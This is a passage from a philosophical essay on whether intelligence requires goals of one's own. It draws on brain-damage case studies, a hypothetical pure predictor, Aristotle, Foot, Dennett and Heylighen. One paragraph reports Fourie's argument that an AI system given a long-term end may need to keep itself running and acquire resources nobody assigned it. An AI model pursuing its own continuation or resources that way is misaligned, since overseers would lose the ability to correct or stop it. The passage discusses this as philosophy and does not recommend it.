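Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe the card game they used to test this. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card and two pay $50, but some cards also carry penalties. Over ten cards, each $100 deck loses the player $250 and each $50 deck gains the player $250. In an experiment published in 1997, healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly before choosing from them, while they still couldn't explain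 which decks were bad. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes did not sweat in advance and kept losing. Several of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that unconscious signals had guided the healthy players. The original experimenters had asked only open questions about what players knew and felt, whereas Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck and estimate its results. When first questioned, after 20 cards, most students could already identify a deck that had served them well so far. They also reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it.

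Bechara and colleagues replied that the main evidence for the hypothesis came from patients, whom Maia and McClelland had not tested. Maia and McClelland (2005) suggested in response that the patients had trouble reversing what they had learned. The $100 decks pay better at first, so players have to overcome an early preference for them. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, similar patients played about as well as healthy people.

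More recent work has added other doubts. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that the students who answered the detailed questions drew about 22 cards from a bad deck with one rare, huge penalty, but only about 15 from a bad deck with frequent penalties. Even healthy players seem to have been swayed by how often they won. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* criticises Damasio's hypothesis as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory that emotional feelings depend on changes in the body, and describes the evidence against that theory as overwhelming.

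Rearranging the cards changed how the patients played, which is the best evidence against Damasio's explanation. But on either explanation, some patients knew which decks would lose them money. That knowledge did not depend on whatever the damage had taken away, whether a feeling or the ability to change a habit.

### Patients who start almost nothing

Patients with auto-activation deficit are much closer to the pharmacologist who wants nothing. They do very little unless someone prompts them. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the condition in 1981. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

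Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his swimming pool, took a few strokes and stopped. He sank to the bottom, aware that he was drowning and that a few strong kicks would save him, but he couldn't bring himself to kick. He came up only when his daughter jumped in to rescue him, and said later that he hadn't wanted to swim any more.

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several small strokes, he would sit in silence in front of his neurologist until he was asked a question, which he answered briefly and very appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said that he had been thinking of nothing. This continued for more than seven years, and he never seemed bored or depressed. His memory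 was intact and his general intellectual level was high.

However, the professor had not found even the first rule of the card-sorting test after 50 attempts. Perhaps discovering a rule takes a drive that answering a question does not. Or the strokes may have damaged two separate abilities that depend on neighbouring parts of the brain.

A patient called LD provides some evidence that the two can come apart. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed him for three years after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. He was a 26-year-old kitchen aide who, when he woke from a coma, started no activity and reported complete mental emptiness. At four months he showed so little initiative that the testers could not finish their assessment. By three years his loss of drive had improved by about 75 per cent since the 15-month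 assessment. He was choosing films, going shopping and, by his own account, dreaming again. His test scores changed much less evenly:

| Test | Typical healthy score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (reasoning about patterns) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Listing words that begin with a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Listing words in a given category | 23 | 8 | 15 |

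LD had lasting problems with memory and planning, so he is not an example of perfect intelligence without motivation. But if solving matrix problems depended heavily on general drive, his score should have risen as his drive returned. Instead, it fell slightly. He got better at listing words, perhaps because this requires people to keep prompting themselves. Practice could also explain that improvement, and LD is only one patient.

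Motivation may matter more for learning something new. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man with a normal IQ. After two strokes he lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. In one task he could win more money by anticipating a green light and moving his eyes early, at the risk of a small fine. Healthy people moved early 42 per cent of the time. KD did so 8 per cent of the time and did not improve with practice. An hour after a dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, his share of early movements rose from 14 to 43 per cent within one session. He seems to have been able to learn the strategy all along, but did so only when the reward began to affect him.

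### What a tester adds

Patients with auto-activation deficit pass intelligence tests "as long as the examiner keeps urging them", according to Scientific American. A defender of the some-end claim can say that the examiner gives them an end. The professor, for instance, is trying to answer a question while he is answering it. He also told his neurologist that he did things "just because I ought to", so he may have kept a sense of duty after losing his enthusiasm.

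*Disconnecting force from money* gives some support to the idea of a borrowed end, because another person's instruction could direct patients' effort when a reward could not. Thirteen patients with the condition squeezed a handgrip as instructed, just as well as thirteen people with Parkinson's disease. When the patients with the condition could win money by squeezing harder, their skin reacted to the amounts on offer, but they did not adjust their grip to match.

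A question may also set off reasoning in a patient who is not aiming at anything. Loring and Meador describe a patient of the neurologist François Lhermitte, an engineer with frontal lobe damage who tended to act on whatever was around him. When Lhermitte quietly said "museum" in an apartment, the man began examining the pictures on the walls as if he were in a gallery. But he believed he was acting voluntarily, and he may have briefly wanted to see the pictures. The behaviour alone does not show whether a prompt gives a patient an end or triggers action without one.

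But a person can want to answer a question without knowing the answer. The tester's request could help the professor only because he was already able to reason, and he had this ability while he sat wanting nothing in particular. One worry about Aristotle's account of medicine is that a doctor who could not want anything would have an ability that could never be used. The professor's case partly answers this worry, because he could use his ability whenever somebody else asked a question.

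A defender can reply that the professor acquired his ability in a life full of ends, since he had studied, taught and wanted to understand things for decades. Two patients with frontal damage from infancy suggest that such a history may matter. One, a woman, was run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other, a man, had a brain tumour removed at three months. Unlike EVR, neither could give good answers about social situations as an adult. Loring and Meador say the two had presumably never learned such answers. The woman had not responded normally to punishment at age three, which could have made this learning harder.

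The damage may also have impaired their learning directly, and two patients are too few to distinguish between the explanations. Even a firm link between motivation and learning would concern how people acquire an ability, and people can keep an ability after losing their motive for learning it.

The professor's reports of mental emptiness help the defender more. He apparently stopped *thinking*, as well as acting, when nobody prompted him. If so, human beings may need some kind of drive to think without prompting. His reports may be inaccurate, since someone with so little initiative might not bother to remember or describe passing thoughts. But they fit the rest of his behaviour well, and they make the some-end claim more believable about using intelligence than about having it.

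### A child who doesn't care about the test

Ordinary test-takers can also find an answer without wanting to find it. Suppose a nine-year-old is taking a matrix-reasoning test. One problem is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last one missing. The first row contains circles, the second squares and the third triangles, and the number of dots inside the shapes goes from one to three along each row. She sees that the missing shape is a triangle with three dots, marks it and turns the page. She doesn't care whether she is right and only wants to go outside.

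The child's end is to get outside, so she is not a counterexample to the some-end claim. But she is not aiming to get the right answers, which are what the test measures. Marking boxes at random would get her outside just as quickly. She marks the triangle because that is what she saw. Similarly, Vermaire's friend Winifred concludes that she can't buy gin, but she doesn't draw that conclusion in order to believe a truth.

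If the child did mark boxes at random, her score would fall, but she would be no less able to reason. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, a low score can mean that a person lacks an ability or only that she isn't using it, so lack of interest is a source of error when a test is meant to measure ability.

### A calculator and a library

Neither patients nor children can show whether something that has never had an end can be intelligent. A calculator, which is a simpler case, gives fifteen for seven plus eight, so it meets the internal standard of addition without wanting anything. A library also wants nothing, yet it contains more information about drugs than any doctor could remember.

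Few people would call a calculator or a library intelligent. A defender of the some-end claim might say this is because they have no ends. To test that explanation, suppose an engineer puts the calculator on wheels and makes it roll towards the light whenever its solar battery runs low, and fits the library with a device that shuts the windows when it rains. Both now have goals by Armstrong's informal definition, which requires only that something reach similar outcomes from different starting points. But the calculator still only does arithmetic and rolls towards light, and the library still can't draw a conclusion from its books.

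This means we can explain, without mentioning ends, why calculators and libraries are not intelligent. It does not prove that intelligence can exist without ends, because intelligence might require both an end and a wide range of abilities.

### A system that only predicts

A system that only predicts what comes next is a more serious test, because prediction can take a great deal of reasoning. Given a table of tide heights, it would assign probabilities to the possible next heights. Given a detective story that breaks off at "the murderer was", it would assign a probability to each character's name.

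Its makers could begin with a huge set of arbitrary numbers that determine its predictions. They would show it many sequences whose continuations they already knew, and after each one they would adjust the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. One common way of scoring a prediction is

penalty = −ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the system gave to what actually came next. If the butler did it and the system gave him a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. At 0.9 it is only about 0.11. When the penalties are low enough, the makers stop adjusting the numbers. Large language models begin with training of this kind, though developers usually train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

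Suppose the finished system names the murderer as often as a good detective would, in stories it has not seen before. It would have to keep track of clues, motives and alibis. This looks like intelligence, so the system seems to be a counterexample to the some-end claim unless it has an end. The obvious candidate is accurate prediction.

There is a reasonable case for this view. The system has the numbers it has because they led to accurate predictions, much as hearts have their structure because it pumped blood. The system also makes accurate predictions from very different stories, which again fits Armstrong's informal definition of a goal.

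The opposing view is that accuracy was only the standard by which the makers selected the system. A jeweller may keep only the roundest pearls, but the pearls are not trying to be round. Once training is over, the system does nothing to find out whether its predictions were right, and it would still give probabilities if the story's last page were missing. A weather forecaster who wanted above all to be accurate might move to a desert, where the weather is easier to predict, or refuse to forecast on difficult days, but the system gives its probabilities whatever the story.

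The comparison with pearls goes a little too far, because a jeweller selects finished objects, whereas training forms the parts of the system. The comparison with hearts is better, but it supports only the claim that the system has a function, since a heart does not want to pump blood. Likewise, a forecaster can have the function of predicting without pursuing accuracy. Training could conceivably produce one that did pursue it, perhaps by acting to make events easier to predict, but that system would be doing more than predicting.

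The system must also represent other people's ends. It can't predict what a poisoner in a story will do next without some grasp of what the poisoner wants. But a novelist can understand what the poisoner wants without sharing the desire to kill.

A defender might say that having a function is enough for having an end, leaving aside whether that end is the system's own. This preserves the some-end claim but makes it much weaker, since even a calculator has the function of adding. Accidental copies are also a problem. Suppose a faulty computer disk happened to fill with exactly the numbers that training had produced. Nobody would have selected those numbers for anything, so on this account of functions the copy would have no function, yet it would solve the same detective stories. If the defender says that only the trained system is intelligent, it is hard to see what ability the copy lacks.

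### Which claim survives?

The answer depends on whether "intelligence" means an ability, its exercise or an excellence:

| Case | Ability | Exercise | Excellence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVR | High on most tests | Good with questions on paper, poor in his own affairs | Lacks good practical judgement |
| The professor | Largely intact, except for card sorting | Almost only when someone prompts him | Gives good answers but directs little of his own life |
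| Indifferent child | Good at matrix problems | Solves them without caring whether she is right | Reasons well but is not a keen student |
| Calculator | Arithmetic only | When someone presses the keys | Accuracy only |
| Library | None, though it helps its readers | None | None in reasoning |
| Predictor | Possibly very broad | When someone supplies a sequence | Accurate prediction, but no judgement about what to do |

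Both cases count against the some-end claim as a claim about ability. The professor could still reason during years in which he pursued very little, but he is the weaker evidence because he had pursued ends before and probably kept some. The predictor, if it is possible, could reason without ever having pursued anything. A critic may doubt that anything could solve detective stories so well and still do nothing except predict, but would then have to say which part of the reasoning requires an end.

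A narrower claim, about using intelligence rather than having it, still holds. People seem to need some drive to think without prompting, and anyone who chooses what to investigate needs an end. The predictor needs neither, because someone else decides what it works on.

Excellence in practical judgement is the easiest case for the defender. Mr M had correctly worked out how to save himself, but he still lay at the bottom of the pool, and nobody would call him a good judge of what to do at that moment.

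## Ends of one's own and ends given by others

The system that only predicts works on whatever people give it. A defender of the some-end claim could say that the system is therefore not intelligent, because intelligence requires ends *of one's own* and the system serves other people's. This is stronger than the some-end claim, since an end given by others would no longer be enough. It depends on Aristotle's distinction between things that exist by nature and things that people make.

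### The oak and the bed

In *Physics* II.1, Aristotle says that natural things, such as animals, plants, earth and fire, have within themselves a source of motion and rest, where "motion" includes growth and alteration. A bed has no such source insofar as it is a bed. It falls or rots because it is wooden. Antiphon inferred that wood is the bed's real nature, because if a planted bed rotted and sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed. Aristotle thinks that a thing's form is its nature more than its matter is, because human beings come from human beings and a growing thing grows towards its form.

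*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses an oak to explain the contrast. An oak grows, feeds itself and produces more oaks because of what it is, so these ends are intrinsic to it. A bed is for sleeping on, but nothing in the wood tends towards that use. The end is extrinsic because it comes from the people who make and use beds. Aristotle adds that the user and the maker know different things. A helmsman knows what shape a helm should have, while the maker knows which wood to use.

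A source of change need not be directed at anything, so Aristotle needs a further argument that natural things have ends. In Physics II.8 he considers the objection that teeth might come about as rain does. Rain falls because rising moisture cools, not in order to make the corn grow, though the corn happens to benefit. Perhaps front teeth also come up sharp by necessity, and the animals whose parts happened to suit them survived while the others died out. Aristotle replies that teeth nearly always come up this way, that coincidences are rare, and that whatever is not a coincidence must be for an end.

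This reply leaves out a third possibility, that something can happen regularly without having a purpose. Aristotle himself says that rain is frequent in winter, yet few people think that winter rain has a purpose. The objection also provides a possible way for useful teeth to become the rule without a purpose, provided that young animals resemble their parents.

Aristotle thinks a thing can have a natural end without having a mind. Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without deliberating, and plants send their roots down for food. He says that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature. A plant therefore has ends of its own but no intelligence, so having such ends could at most be one of several requirements for intelligence.

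Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts in Aristotle's sense because their ends come from design, training and use, however complicated their inner workings are. People may also give different ends to the hardware, the trained model and the service built on it, and these ends can conflict. An imposed end can require further ends. Aristotle says in *Physics* II.9 that a saw must be made of iron to cut. Fourie argues that a system with a long-term end may similarly need to keep running and acquire resources, even though nobody gave it those ends.

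### What makes something a failure

Suppose a frog snaps at a lead pellet. Most people would call this a mistake, even though the frog has no opinion about what it should eat. Philosophers who think living things have ends explain the mistake in different ways.

Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot would compare the frog with the life of its kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (revised in 2026), Thompson holds that we can't describe an organism as eating without assuming that it is taking in something that normally nourishes its kind. Boyle and Lavin rely on a similar notion of form. The frog fails because frogs live on insects and get nothing from lead. But not every departure from the norm is a failure. Foot says a blue tit without the blue patch on its head has no defect, because it can live its life just as well.

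Critics doubt that this picture of stable life forms fits modern biology, which explains species by genes that change over time. Defenders reply that biologists must already have the idea of a life form to pick out living things at all. Their reply is reasonable as an account of how people identify organisms, but it is less clear that it shows organisms really have the ends we use to identify them.

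Foot applies the idea to human reasoning too. She thinks that vices are defects in how people respond to reasons, and that nobody reasons well about what to do while ignoring what human beings need. She discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose to die rather than serve in the SS. She says that if a theory of rationality makes his choice seem doubtfully rational, that counts against the theory.

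On this view the poisoner reasons badly, which would support the true-good claim for human beings. But the standard comes from the human life form, and a rational being of another kind might have different needs. Foot's account therefore can't show that every possible intelligent being must have good ends, or even that they would all share the same ends.

Ruth Millikan appeals to history instead. She uses "proper function" to mean what something is for because of how it was designed or selected. The frog's tongue fails when it catches a pellet, because catching insects explains why frogs have such tongues.

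Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, illustrates this approach with the part of a drinks machine that recognises American quarters. If it accepts a metal slug, it makes an error. Suppose the device then goes, unchanged, to Panama, where it cannot distinguish some quarter-balboas from quarters because American mints struck them from the same stock. If the local drinks company chose the device to detect quarter-balboas, accepting them is correct from the first coin, and accepting an American quarter is now the error. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing, though people may soon put the device to use.

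Another account derives an organism's standards from its need to keep itself alive. Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo have developed this idea within the "enactive" approach to the mind, and Francis Heylighen combines it with natural selection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. An organism continually makes its own parts, a process called autopoiesis, and it dies if the process stops. Things are therefore good or bad for the organism depending on whether they help or hinder this process. Unlike a river that is drying up, a thirsty animal acts to replace the water it has lost.

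Death would come too late to guide an organism, so it needs earlier signs. Heylighen calls these "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because they stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can kill it. Even a bacterium changes direction when the food around it gets scarcer. Such signs can mislead, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. An organism then makes an error if it follows the sign and is harmed. The frog makes this kind of error if the pellet looks like a fly.

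These accounts agree about an ordinary frog but not about some stranger cases:

| Source of the end | A male spider mates and his mate eats him | An exact copy of a frog forms by chance and swallows a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Life form | Success, since this is how such spiders live | Failure, if the copy has the life form of a frog |
| History of selection | Success, since mating passed on his ancestors' traits | No failure, since the copy's parts have no history |
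| Self-maintenance | Failure, unless reproduction counts as part of maintaining oneself | Failure, since lead does not keep it alive |

The frog formed by chance, like the accidental copy of the predictor, is a problem for anyone who bases intelligence on a history of selection. It has no such history, but it would hunt, hide and learn as well as any other frog.

### An argument for ends of one's own

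These accounts explain how something could have an end that no maker gave it. To show that intelligence requires such an end, a defender could argue as follows:

1. Real situations offer far more possibilities than anything could examine, so an intelligent being must pick out what is relevant.
2. Things are relevant only in relation to an end.
3. If the end is somebody else's, things are relevant only to that other person, and whatever does the sorting is just a tool.
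4. So an intelligent being has ends of its own.
5. Only things that maintain themselves, as organisms do, have ends of their own.
6. So only such things are intelligent.

Heylighen makes a good case for the first premise. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can unfold in 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, ways. A 500-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms, and nothing could check them all. In animals, much of the selection among possibilities depends on values. For example, animals notice dangers and opportunities in what they see and largely ignore the background.

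The second premise is more doubtful, because things can also be relevant to a question. A muddy footprint is relevant to who committed a murder, whether or not anyone wants the murderer caught. The predictor could give the footprint its proper weight simply because footprints in such stories tend to reveal the culprit. Somebody has to want an answer before anyone asks the question, but that concerns the use of intelligence.

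Heylighen also thinks that a system with one overriding goal would have to consider every possibility, because it would lack the many values that narrow an animal's search. Chess programs are evidence against this. Their only goal is a good result on the board, yet they beat the best human players without examining every possible game, because they have learned or been given shortcuts for judging positions. Flexible behaviour outside chess needs many more shortcuts, but that does not mean each must be a separate value.

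Heylighen accepts something close to the fifth premise but still rejects the conclusion. He thinks that intelligence depends on values, but that these can be taken from others. He calls language models "allotelic" because their goals come from others. If the electricity failed, a model would do nothing to restore it, because the people who run the data centre look after that. Yet he says that these models show remarkable intelligence, and that they pick out what is relevant using values absorbed from human writing, without any drive to keep themselves going.

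Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reach a similar position with a different argument. They define intelligence by motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that motivation requires "grounding", a link between symbols and something outside them, because without it no state could count as better than another. But motivation does not require a body. They regard survival as just one difficult, long-lasting goal, and think that a complicated enough goal in a digital world could require as much intelligence.

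They imagine someone telling a program on a server to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The person will pass an identity check or transfer money when asked, but must not contribute ideas. The program might sell code, compare what each kind of work earns, and do more of whatever pays best. They say an algorithm that cares about nothing and only follows instructions could be intelligent, and they treat the ability to invent new goals as a feature of *human* intelligence.

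The example is a good reason to doubt that intelligent planning needs a body or a self-chosen goal. It is weaker support for the claim that intelligence needs motivation, because Ma and Narayanan include motivation in their definition of intelligence. They also say that prediction needs no grounding, so someone with a less demanding definition could count the pure predictor as intelligent.

### Does it matter where an end came from?

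Suppose a duke orders a servant to poison a rival, while the rival's brother plans the same murder out of jealousy. The servant and the brother choose the same drug, plan around the same food taster and prepare the same alibi. Their plans are equally clever, even though the brother's end is more his own than the servant's.

A defender of the third premise can answer that the servant has ends too, such as keeping his job, and that he adopts the duke's end for their sake. This is a fair reply, since anyone who takes orders also has ends of his own. But it explains why the servant obeys, not how he finds a drug that the taster won't notice. The premise would be false if a being with no end but the duke's could find the same drug, and the defender hasn't shown that such a being is impossible.

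It is also unclear what makes an end one's own. If the end must not come from anybody else, people have very few ends of their own. Aristotle thought that parents and lawmakers shape what a child will find worth doing, but the adult's love of justice is still the adult's own. If it is enough that the being now pursues the end without needing instructions, a machine might acquire an end of its own from its makers, as a child does from its parents. If the end must benefit the being itself, a soldier who dies for strangers would not be acting for an end of his own.

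Dennett argues that even human purposes come from something else. The dispute is partly about "intentionality", the property of being *about* something, as a belief can be about a horse. John Searle and others hold that people have this property in their own right, while an encyclopedia or a chess computer has it only because people use it. Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the year 2401. You build a robot to carry your hibernation capsule, find energy and avoid danger, and then you enter the capsule. The robot's moves are good or bad according to whether they protect you.

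Dennett (1994) says in *Postscript, 1994* that we too are "survival machines", a phrase from Richard Dawkins, except that we serve our genes. Nanay (2006) explains that this strategy is surprising because Dennett accepts that a computer's intentionality is derived and claims that ours is derived in the same way.

The comparison is imperfect because the robot's builder wanted to survive, while genes don't want anything. A critic can therefore say that our purposes are original because nobody had them before we did. Dennett still has a good point against the third premise, since learning that natural selection or a designer had shaped our purposes would not make anyone worse at mathematics.

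### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Dennett also doubts that there is any deeper fact about whether something really has a goal. On his view, we attribute goals to a thing when this helps us predict what it will do, usually because its workings are too complicated to follow. For example, a chess player who thinks of the computer as wanting to protect its queen can often predict its next move.

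This makes the some-end claim much easier to satisfy, because anything that behaves intelligently enough will probably be easier to predict if we credit it with some aim. But we could say the same of a thermostat, so we would no longer learn much about intelligence from the claim. The pure predictor is also a difficult case for this view, because "it tries to be accurate" and "it gives likely continuations" lead us to expect the same answers. The third premise would also have to change, since whether an end was "really" the thing's own would depend on which description was useful.

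Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They examine a measure from Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which something has a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that always takes the best route through a maze to some cheese scores highly, and one that wanders at random scores zero. But if the maze contains no cheese, a mouse desperate for cheese and a mouse indifferent to it get the same score.

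It is also hard to say which goal the mouse has. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. Adding a second mouse makes the goal even harder to identify, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be trying to mislead its rival.

Examining a system's internals does not necessarily reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, so Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in those numbers. The experiment is weak evidence for this, since the numbers determine how a network sorts things, and testing the network on examples from both tasks might well reveal which one it had learned.

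The difficulty of identifying the mouse's exact goal is more serious, but it arises for people too. Someone who walks to the kitchen may not know whether she wants cheese or just a break from work, but it would be odd to conclude that she has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard show that an observer's choices affect which goal a measure detects, which is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a machine has one particular goal. They do not show that whether something has a goal at all depends only on the observer.

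### Could a machine have practical wisdom?

Even if ends given by others are enough for intelligence, a machine might lack what Aristotle required of a moral agent. Groff and Symons argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that no machine could have full virtue, which combines good character with practical wisdom. Their argument depends little on where a machine's ends come from.

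Groff and Symons accept for the sake of argument that a machine could behave as though it had a good character. It would lack the feelings that belong to good character in people, but training on many examples of admirable decisions might produce the right responses in familiar situations. They call this the morality of a "nice teenager". An adult with practical wisdom also knows when to break a rule and what to do instead.

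Suppose you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then get your only chance to hear a band you have wanted to see all your life. Groff and Symons think some adults would reasonably forgive you for going, though a teenager might insist that you keep the promise. They think no rule determines how much a promise about flowers should count against a lifelong wish. If designers trained a machine on examples of keeping promises and on examples of pursuing worthwhile experiences, it would still need some way to choose between them. It might learn to choose from a third set of examples, but it would then need a way to decide when to rely on that set.

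Aristotle thought that no set of rules could replace good judgement. But a machine that learns from examples doesn't have to follow a rule that anyone could write down, and its examples could be whole situations in which a wise person has already weighed everything together. People also learn judgement from a limited number of cases. Heylighen says that recent chatbots resolve tricky moral dilemmas quite well, which counts against the prediction that they would be stuck with a teenager's rigid rules.

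Groff and Symons can reply that giving the right answer is not the same as having practical wisdom, just as someone may act well from good habit without understanding why. Their case then depends on a general view of causation. They hold that practical wisdom is a power whose exercise does not consist of regular sequences, even merely probable ones, and that machine learning produces only such sequences. Someone who thinks the human brain also works by regular sequences must conclude either that such sequences can amount to practical wisdom or that no human has ever had it.
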